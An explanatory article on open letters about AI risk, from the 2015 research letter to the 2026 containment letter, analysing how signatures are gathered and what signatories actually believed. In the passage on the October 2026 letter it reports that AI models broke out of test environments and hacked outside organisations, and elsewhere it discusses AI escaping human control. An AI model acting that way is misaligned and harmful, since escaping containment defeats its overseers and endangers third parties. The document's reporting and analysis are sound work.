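# What signatures on open letters about AI risk reveal about what experts believe

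## Which open letters on AI risk have experts signed, and how are signatures collected?

An open letter is a public text that a few people draft and others, the signatories, endorse by adding their names. Signatories usually cannot amend the text. AI researchers have signed letters about the dangers of their own field since January 2015. Company executives, economists and celebrities have since joined them, and campaigners and journalists cite the lists of names as evidence of what experts think. For example, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the group behind several of the letters, as saying of the race to build superhuman AI that the American public does not want it "and experts want to ban it". Some experts do want a ban, but a list of names cannot show by itself how many do, or what they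 had in mind when they signed.

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of every human. P(doom) is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Signers don't have to state their p(doom), so two people whose estimates differ a hundredfold can sign the same letter.

### Facts, priorities and demands

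The sentences in these letters can be sorted into three kinds. A claim of fact describes the world, for instance that AI systems could escape human control. A claim of priority is about how much effort a problem deserves. A demand names an action somebody should take, such as halting the training of new systems.

A researcher can believe that AI might kill everyone and still refuse to sign a demand for a pause, perhaps because a pause would let less careful companies take the lead. Another can want the pause because of job losses or disinformation, without thinking about extinction at all. So before counting the signatures on a letter, it helps to check whether the letter states a belief about risk or demands a policy.

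| Text | Date | Organiser | Core request | Signatories | Kinds of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 research letter | 11 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 70 at launch, later 11,251; AI researchers first, then many professions | Mostly priority |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810; researchers, executives, general public | Fact and demand |
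| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | More than 350 at launch; AI scientists, company heads, other academics, public figures | Priority |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Over 700 at launch, later 134,015; scientists, politicians, clergy, celebrities, general public | Demand |
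| "We Must Act Now" | 13 July 2026 | Four economists | Study the economics of powerful AI and build institutions for it | Over 200; economists, AI researchers, some executives | Fact and a loose demand |
| Pacing statement | 28 July 2026 | AI company employees | US support for tools that could slow AI development | 1,134 at launch, over 1,300 by the end of the month; company employees | Fact and demand |
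| Containment letter | 13 October 2026 | A group of scientists | International body for containment standards and incident reports | 400 to 420, from 34 countries; mostly scientists | Fact and demand |

### The seven texts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The research letter came out a week later. Elon Musk and dozens of other signatories had attended the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter for FLI on 11 January. On the same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, put the count at over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. *AI Magazine* later reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust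 and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with an editor's note that put the count at nearly 7,000, including filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a total of 11,251.

The letter is very mild. Its factual claims are that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more, and it mentions dangers only as "potential pitfalls". It also calls research on safe and useful AI "both important and timely" and recommends more of it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent sceptic of existential risk from AI; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. Since LeCun and Yudkowsky could both agree to the text,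 their signatures are very little help in judging how dangerous either thinks AI is.

The 2023 pause letter is much longer and more specific, and signatories had to accept it as a whole. The page for the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* says Bengio signed on 29 March. The letter's factual claims include that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and that the laboratories are in "an out-of-control race". It calls on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories cannot arrange one quickly. The letter also proposes further policies, including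 watermarking, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It contains four rhetorical questions, such as whether we should automate away all the jobs, which strictly speaking assert nothing.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, went to the other extreme with a statement of a single 22-word sentence, according to which mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This presupposes that the risk is big enough to be worth reducing, but it leaves the size of the risk open and demands nothing of anyone in particular. Press reports at the time counted more than 350 names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with Hinton, Bengio, AI professors from Chinese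 universities and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The web page of the *Statement on AI Risk* labels every name as either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", which at least lets a reader separate the computer scientists from the congressman and the climate campaigner. The sorting is a bit rough, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic is listed as an AI scientist, while Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist with a Turing Award, is listed as a notable figure.

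Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement consists almost entirely of a demand to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The background is in a separate paragraph above the statement, and even that paragraph describes the companies' plans as having "raised concerns", up to and including extinction. This is a claim about people's worries and doesn't commit anyone to a view of the risk itself.

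The signature count for this statement has changed more than any other. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported more than 700 names on the first day, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000. FLI's own page once showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the figure has since reached 134,015. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and a papal adviser. At this size, the great majority must be members of the public, so the total should not be read as a number of experts. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of the lists, found that the leaders of all the major AI companies had signed the extinction statement but that none had signed this one as of October 2025.

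"We Must Act Now" is about the economy, so it belongs in this series only with that caveat. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the letter, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026), as well as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google (CMS, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

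The letter's factual claims are large but conditional. As The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* summarises them, AI could become "radically more powerful" within a decade, and this could set off a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. Forbes (2026) quotes the sentence on possible consequences, which include both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. The letter calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the matter and, in the words that the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces, to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed" to steer AI towards complementing people. It does not specify which incentives or institutions.

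The text is vague enough that people who are unsure what is coming can sign it without pretending to know. Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, said in the Stanford announcement that "we are driving in the fog". In the same announcement, Brynjolfsson described the gap between AI's capabilities and economists' understanding as the source of "the greatest opportunities of our era", while Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates, wanted AI redirected to minimise its risks. Signatures on this text alone don't justify counting these 200 people among the experts worried about extinction.

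Fifteen days later, employees of the AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It claims that companies may be close to automating AI research, with "a real risk" that AI development then outruns human understanding and control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but does not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

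The letter had 1,134 signatures when it launched on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by the end of the month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Because only employees could sign, it is possible to estimate what share of eligible people signed, which is not possible for a petition open to the whole internet. Andrew Trask divided the signatures from each lab by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, as reported in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. These figures are rough, and the headcounts include many people who do no AI research.

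The latest letter, from 13 October 2026, is the most concrete. Over the summer, several companies had disclosed that their models broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The scientists' letter, quoted at length in BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), opens with those incidents, which are on the public record. It also includes a forecast that, without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging". The signatories want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet for now, and an international body to set containment standards and register failures. Reuters (2026), in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, counted around 400 signatories from 34 countries, while the Spanish agency EFE, in CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos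 de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026), counted 420. Hinton and Bengio signed again. LeCun did not. He does not deny that the incidents happened, but has argued that they mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risk.

### From draft to published list

Few signatories help write the letters they sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else "only found out about the letter when asked to sign". FLI also conceded that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and several said so publicly at the time.

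The October 2026 letter seems to have had a wider circle of advisers. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, quotes University of Toronto professor David Lie, who said that the group drafted it "after talking with people across both the AI and security communities". Advisers can change the wording before the text is final, while people who receive the finished version can only sign or decline.

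Organisers usually collect the most important signatures privately before publication, which is how the superintelligence statement could start with 700 signatories and the pacing statement with 1,134. Reporters learned that the pacing statement was circulating before it came out. For some letters, a public web form then opens, and the list becomes a mixture of people the organisers sought out and people who happened to visit the page. Personal networks probably matter a lot in the private phase. One letter with a drafter in Toronto had 400-odd signatories in October 2026, of whom nearly 70, or around one in six, were Canadian. That is far above Canada's share of the world's scientists, but less surprising given where the drafter was based. Organisers publish the names of those who signed, but not normally how many people they approached or who declined.

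Identity checks on the pause letter failed at first. Somebody shared the embargoed text on social media, and pranksters added other people's names before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was ready. LeCun's name was on the list for a while, and he had to say publicly that he had not signed. By 31 March FLI had tightened its process and declared that all the signatories "on top of the list" were genuine, an assurance that did not cover the whole list. FLI now says it checks every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of staff review each one. It labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared the signature. The Center for AI Safety, which had a far shorter list, confirmed its signatories in 2023 by email or personal contact.

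Employees who sign a letter about their own industry also have to consider that their employer can read the list. In February 2026 staff of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter against military demands to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous and all verified as coming from current employees. The pacing statement also allowed anonymous signatures. A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, just under a quarter of the total, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anonymous signatures carry less risk for the signer and may therefore be more candid, but readers have to trust the organisers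 that each one comes from a real employee, and they cannot tell whether that employee trains models or works in sales.

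## What did the signatories of the two 2023 letters mean by signing?

A month after the pause letter came out, two computer science students at MIT wrote to people who had signed it to ask why. Journalists had covered famous signatories such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, but hardly anyone had looked into what the other early signatories thought. The students' paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), found that almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause, and that few had signed because they agreed with most of the text.

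### Who answered the students

The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public. To get more replies, they also wrote to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%). They interviewed 21 people, and the others filled in an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. The paper also quotes Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice president who had not signed the letter, so the number of signatories may be slightly below 37.

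The paper is coursework and was not peer reviewed. It acknowledges an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". It also notes that it covers only people who signed, which leaves out anyone who shared the worry but disliked the proposed solution. But all the interviewees read and approved what the paper says about them.

The paper has further problems that make it rather weak evidence of how common certain reasons for signing were, though it is good evidence that they existed. About three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, and these early signatories' reasons may differ from those of the thousands who found the web form later. The paper also mostly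 reports its findings as "almost none" or "a large majority", without counts.

### Signing for a pause that few expected

Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told the students that he did not believe anybody who signed would expect a six-month pause. Some of the others liked the idea of a pause but had no confidence it would happen, and several thought it was the wrong step. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic view in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

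Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, gave the most general reason for signing. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that what mattered to him was that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Struckman and Kupiec report that every signatory they heard from thought companies were developing AI too fast.

Most of these conversations took place between 20 April and 8 May 2023, when the laboratories had shown no sign of pausing. Some of the scepticism could be hindsight, since people don't much like admitting that they hoped for something that didn't happen. But at least one signatory had voiced it earlier. In a University of California, Irvine, article published before 12 April (Murray, 2023), Pierre Baldi, a computer science professor who signed on the first day, doubted that a real pause was possible worldwide.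 He thought the letter would be useful "for raising awareness about the issues" even without one.

The organisers seem to have been more hopeful than their signatories. In its answers to common questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its "central hope" as a pause in which the companies racing each other would coordinate on safety. It also addressed readers who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at almost any task, is just hype. FLI told them "That's OK", since AI is growing more powerful whatever we call it. So even FLI did not think that people needed to believe in AGI to support the letter.

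Stuart Russell, whom FLI consulted on the text of its open letter, felt that many people misunderstood it. He explained that the technology was moving very fast and governments slowly, and that a pause would let regulation catch up (remarks reproduced in Sharma, 2025, for the World Economic Forum).

### Developers, regulators and the public

Most of the respondents did not expect a pause, so they treated the letter as a way to get attention. Struckman and Kupiec divide the respondents' intended audience into AI developers, regulators and the general public.

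Many respondents felt some sympathy for the developers, whom they saw as caught in a race that no single company could leave without losing ground. Peter Reiner, who works on neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought that companies had slowed down, but conceded that it was impossible to know. Perilli considered it naive to expect a letter to slow them down, because people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way.

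Others wanted governments to hear them. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." John Edwards of Aston Business School said governments generally don't understand technology except as a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving, although he expected it to "probably mess it up".

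Nearly everyone had the public in mind as the audience. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. Vardi disagreed with almost every line, but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates rejected both the request and the argument for it, but signed because the main signatories were prominent enough for the letter to have an impact. His decision depended partly on who else had signed, which makes it a bit harder to read the list as a set of independent judgements.

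### What worried them

The respondents' fears varied widely. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about existential risk, and argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Vardi, by contrast, said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that we must deal with the dangers already present. Isola worried most about weapons. Rosman talked about criminals who clone a voice to fake a kidnapping, and said AI could help people produce toxic agents. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, and was almost alone in raising AI's environmental impact. Most of the interviewees mentioned job losses.

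Nearly every signatory could find a concern they shared in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Its four rhetorical questions are about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds replacing us, and losing control of civilisation. Someone who cared only about the question on jobs could sign in good conscience.

Many interviewees worried about the technology itself. Even the developers cannot explain why their models behave as they do, and several respondents thought that releasing such systems was bad engineering. Padhraic Smyth, a colleague of Baldi's who also signed, told Murray that researchers can write down the mathematics by which a model learns but lack the tools to work out what it can do afterwards. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding it), told the students that the system will optimise whatever objective you specify, which may not be what you really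 wanted.

Arguments for extinction risk often start from this problem, but one can accept it and still think extinction very unlikely. Barto also talked about propaganda and about software companies that test their products on the public. In May he also signed the extinction statement. In his interview he took the control problem seriously but didn't estimate how likely it was to end in disaster.

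### The extinction statement, phrase by phrase

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, noted that many leading figures in AI who had not signed the pause letter signed the second 2023 letter. They could sign it because its single sentence did not ask them to stop anything.

The phrase "the risk of extinction" doesn't specify how large the risk is or when it might arise. The Center for AI Safety specified in its press release that the risk came from "advanced, future AI systems". This rules out GPT-4, but "future" could mean anything from two years to two hundred years away.

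Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers who criticised the statement, took **"from AI"** to imply an autonomous system that goes rogue. They thought people misusing AI were a more likely and more immediate danger. But Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, apparently had a wider set of dangers in mind. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) includes his list of pathways to "societal-scale risks", one of which is the use of AI to create bioweapons. A signatory could therefore have been thinking of a terrorist with a very capable AI assistant rather than an autonomous system.

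**"Should be a global priority".** Lazar and colleagues define global priorities as the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces, and they were not convinced that extinction from AI was one of them. Their definition is demanding. The wording is "a" global priority, and governments and international bodies have many. Someone who thought AI risk deserved a few hundred specialists and a modest budget could also have agreed with the sentence.

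The phrase "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" caused the most trouble, because "alongside" can mean either that AI belongs on the same list as the other two or that it is just as bad. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported the stronger version for the New York Times, describing AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. The organisers had encouraged this reading. In the headline of their press release they put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and Hendrycks said in it that AI needed the same level of effort. But the signatories had signed only the sentence, not the press release.

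The comparison to pandemics and nuclear war also fits poorly with the word "extinction", because most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, even if they killed enormous numbers of people. Readers may take the statement to be about very large disasters or about the end of the species, depending on whether they focus on the examples or on the first half.

### How people at 0.1% and 50% can both sign

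These ambiguities leave room for at least three readings:

- **Alarmed:** extinction from AI is fairly likely, and the world should act accordingly.
- **Precautionary:** extinction may well be unlikely, but even a small chance of it deserves serious effort.
- **Comparative:** AI is the same class of problem as pandemics and nuclear war, and it doesn't matter much whether it could kill literally everyone.

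The precautionary reading is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number of people:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

A 0.1% probability of human extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and most people would call a problem of that size a global priority. Someone whose probability is 50% gets 4 billion expected deaths. The two estimates differ by a factor of 500, but both people can sign without contradicting themselves.

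How likely extinction must be for someone to agree with the statement depends on what they count as a global priority. If a global priority is anything that carries more than a million expected deaths, a probability above 0.0125% is enough, but if the threshold is 100 million, the probability has to be above 1.25%. The statement doesn't specify a threshold, so each signatory applies their own.

This simplified calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction look even worse. It also has no time frame, although a 0.1% risk per year is far more alarming than 0.1% per century. The statement is about mitigating the risk, so it also matters whether anything can reduce it. If a programme could remove a tenth of the 0.1% risk, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If no programme could reduce the risk, there would be little point in making it a priority, however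 high the probability. Some people refuse on principle to multiply huge losses by tiny probabilities that are little more than guesses, so they might not sign at 0.1% even though this calculation would justify signing.

People can also agree on a probability and support different policies. Koppel's 1% corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, which he thought was enough to rule out building systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone else could accept the same 1% and conclude that companies should keep building them while spending more on safety research.

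### What three signatories said they meant

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement and was surprised by the headlines. Two days after it came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He thought that AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which was worth taking seriously but no reason to panic, and he had believed the statement said this.

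Schneier has explained how he made the mistake. A month before he was asked to sign, he had given a talk about technologies becoming too powerful for our systems of governance, in which he mentioned AI together with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. When the request came, he put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket", and thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He later felt that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison.

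This is a purely comparative reading, and it is hard to reconcile with the literal text, which presupposes the risk that Schneier denied. Anyone who counted him among the experts who believed in extinction risk from AI would have been wrong. Because he reads technical documents carefully for a living, his skimming the sentence makes it more plausible that other signatories did too.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said that he had "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view, which he associated with Yann LeCun, that there was nothing to worry about. Hassabis said that nobody knew the probability or the timescale, only that the risk was "nonzero". He suspected that it was significant, but called himself a cautious optimist who expected things to go well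 if there was enough time to do the work properly.

Hassabis's account is close to the precautionary reading, but adds a tactical motive. He wanted to be able to tell LeCun's supporters that he, Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei all thought the risk worth discussing. That did not require them to agree on how large the risk was. Hassabis gave this account some years later, when he knew how the debate had gone, so it may be tidier than his thinking at the time. Critics also suspect that company heads had commercial reasons to sign.

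About six weeks after the statement, Bill Gates asked in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* what would happen if a future AI decided it no longer needed humans and wanted to get rid of us. He listed this next to job losses and interference in elections, called all of them fair questions, and argued that we could probably deal with them because we had controlled the threats from earlier innovations. The headline of *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) quotes him as saying the situation is "not as grim as some people think". Gates took the extinction scenario more seriously than Schneier did, but nothing in his argument suggests he thought it likely.

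None of these three held the alarmed view in 2023, but many other signatories may have. Schneier spoke up because the headlines had attributed to him an opinion he did not hold. A signatory who did expect a catastrophe would have found the same headlines accurate and had less reason to write a correction.

The organisers also asked little of signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's preamble, the statement was for people who "take some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the topic further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming eccentric. Two years later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the aim more strongly, as establishing "a consensus about risks from AI". Schneier, Hassabis and Gates all fit the preamble's description,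 at least if "severe" does not have to mean extinction. But the consensus is pretty thin, since one of the three rejected the risk named in the statement.

### Did most signatories think that runaway AI was far off?

Besides criticising the wording, Lazar and colleagues suggested that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a significant scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, the case for treating extinction as urgent would be weaker. They argued that the harms AI was already causing should come first.

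They presented this as their own opinion and cited no poll. They argued roughly that if the signatories believed existing systems, or their immediate successors, might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated. On this argument, the signatories presumably did not believe it, because they were doing neither.

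The weak point is inferring what people believe from what they do. A company head might think the danger is close and still carry on, because stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in TIME two months earlier that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would go on without them. This reasoning may be self-serving, but people who accept it will behave just like people who think the danger is decades away.

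The two options also leave out a middle position. Someone could think that the next few generations of AI carry a 1% risk, which is far too high to ignore but, for many people, not high enough to justify shutting down an industry overnight. They could think this without believing in a distant, unforeseeable breakthrough.

Schneier quoted the claim and agreed with it, but he was only one of more than 350 signatories. Hassabis said that nobody had any idea of the timescale, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The MIT students asked their respondents whether AGI was likely within a lifetime, but those people had signed the other letter, and "within a lifetime" could mean five years or fifty. The claim could well have been true of many signatories, particularly the climate scientists and public figures who did not work on AI, but there is no good evidence on whether it was true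 of most.

### Refusing for opposite reasons

A missing signature is no easier to interpret. Hassabis and Yudkowsky both declined to sign the pause letter, and a reader who saw only the list of signatories might think neither was worried about AI.

Hassabis objected that a six-month moratorium would not help, because only the companies that signed would stop, China would have to join for it to work, and nobody was in a position to monitor it. He also thought that a long pause could make things worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a lone programmer might end up with the power of a data centre at home. The race would then involve countless unknown people rather than a few leaders who at least knew each other, as in 2023.

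The argument about chips is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against the six-month pause the letter proposed, since hardware does not change that much in six months. The Future of Life Institute had also already responded to part of the worry about competitors, saying that six months was too short for them to catch up. It was harder to say who would monitor a pause. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter either, and he gave a reason similar to Hassabis's, that if people in America stopped, people in China would not.

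Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because, he wrote in TIME, it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He thought that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and that making such systems safe could easily take 30 years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and he wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

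Yet Yudkowsky also wrote that the six-month moratorium, the letter's central demand, "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected everyone who had signed. He still refused to sign, while Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line. Part of the difference between them has nothing to do with AI. Some people, like Rosman, sign a letter if it pushes in roughly the right direction, while others sign only if they would be happy to defend what it asks for.

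The stricter standard has some merit. The pause letter says that the new safety protocols should make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Suppose a signatory believes that nobody knows how to write such protocols. If the companies paused, adopted some rules and declared them sufficient, they could fairly ask why that person had signed a letter proposing exactly this. The counterargument is that coordination is difficult and time may be short, so people who wait for a text they fully agree with will never support anything.

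Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at Irvine, refused to sign for another reason. He told Murray that companies were adopting the models faster than researchers could understand them, and that this could have "catastrophic consequences". But he thought the letter did not focus enough on concrete dangers and workable plans. He saw the real danger as people relying on the models in critical applications because they seem clever enough, when they are not reliable. His colleagues Baldi and Smyth had broadly similar concerns about poorly understood systems, and both signed.

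### Later changes of mind

Signatures reflect opinions at the time of signing, and opinions on AI have changed quickly. Yoshua Bengio, who signed both letters, wrote in April 2023 that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his mind.

Schneier ended his June 2023 post by saying that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". But in 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill us all. This surprised some long-time readers of his blog, who knew him as a sceptic. He may have become more worried about extinction. But people also recommend books that they only partly agree with, so an endorsement on a book jacket, like a signature, doesn't reliably show how much of the text someone agrees with.

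Gates's change is easier to see because he wrote another essay. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he warned in August 2026 that AI was advancing faster than governments and society were preparing for it, and that it might lead to systems that humans struggle to control. He still said a lot about more ordinary problems. GeekWire describes his support for a tax on robots and a proposal to reserve some jobs for humans. He had called the risks manageable six weeks after signing the extinction statement, but he now sounded considerably closer to its literal wording.

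## What do signatories' published comments on the 2025 and 2026 statements show?

Struckman and Kupiec had to email signatories of the pause letter to find out why they had signed. The organisers of two later statements published signatories' comments, so anyone can compare how different signatories interpreted the same text. Supporters of the October 2025 superintelligence statement disagreed about whether they had asked for a ban. On the July 2026 pacing statement, 70 employees of AI companies left comments, and only a few clearly asked for the slowdown described in some headlines.

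### Ban, moratorium or safety requirement?

The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement is "not lifted before" there is both public support and scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. The statement leaves open who decides whether scientists agree, how much of the public has to be in favour, and who enforces the prohibition in the meantime.

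How long the prohibition would last depends on when, if ever, the conditions are met. The same wording is therefore a request for a delay of about ten years from someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem in that time, and for a permanent ban from someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence.

The remarks Hardin collected in the organisers' press release cover most of this range. Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark said that experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Taken literally, the statement is closer to Tegmark's description, since it uses the word "prohibition". Russell may have been thinking of new medicines, which companies can't sell until they have shown them to be safe, but which aren't usually described as banned.

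Yoshua Bengio's remark is compatible with Russell's. He thought that efforts to "safely advance toward superintelligence" would require AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and more say for the public. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council, said that the technology must not be unleashed "until and unless" its developers know that it cannot escape human control. Both set demanding conditions but accept that somebody might meet them.

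Others seem to have wanted a more permanent prohibition. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would by definition be a power that "we could neither understand nor control". Under that definition, there can never be a well-founded consensus that it is controllable. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building it unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", so proof of safety would answer only part of his objection. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also considered it unnecessary.

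The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt may not have been thinking of superintelligence as the statement defines it. He complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies" to sell advertising, and said this was what the companies meant by superintelligence. A chatbot can do all of that and still fall far short of the statement's definition.

The Future of Life Institute chose these remarks for a press release, so we can't infer from them which reading was most common. Some signatories also explained their views elsewhere, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he took the text to forbid any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. He pointed out that many of the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence for years.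 If they were right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development until then.

Mowshowitz also quotes US congressman Don Beyer, who said developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger", a much weaker request than the one he signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed because he found the statement "basically common sense", and added that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

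Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, criticised the statement for its lack of detail. He argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", and he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that superintelligence must first be shown to be safe. Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

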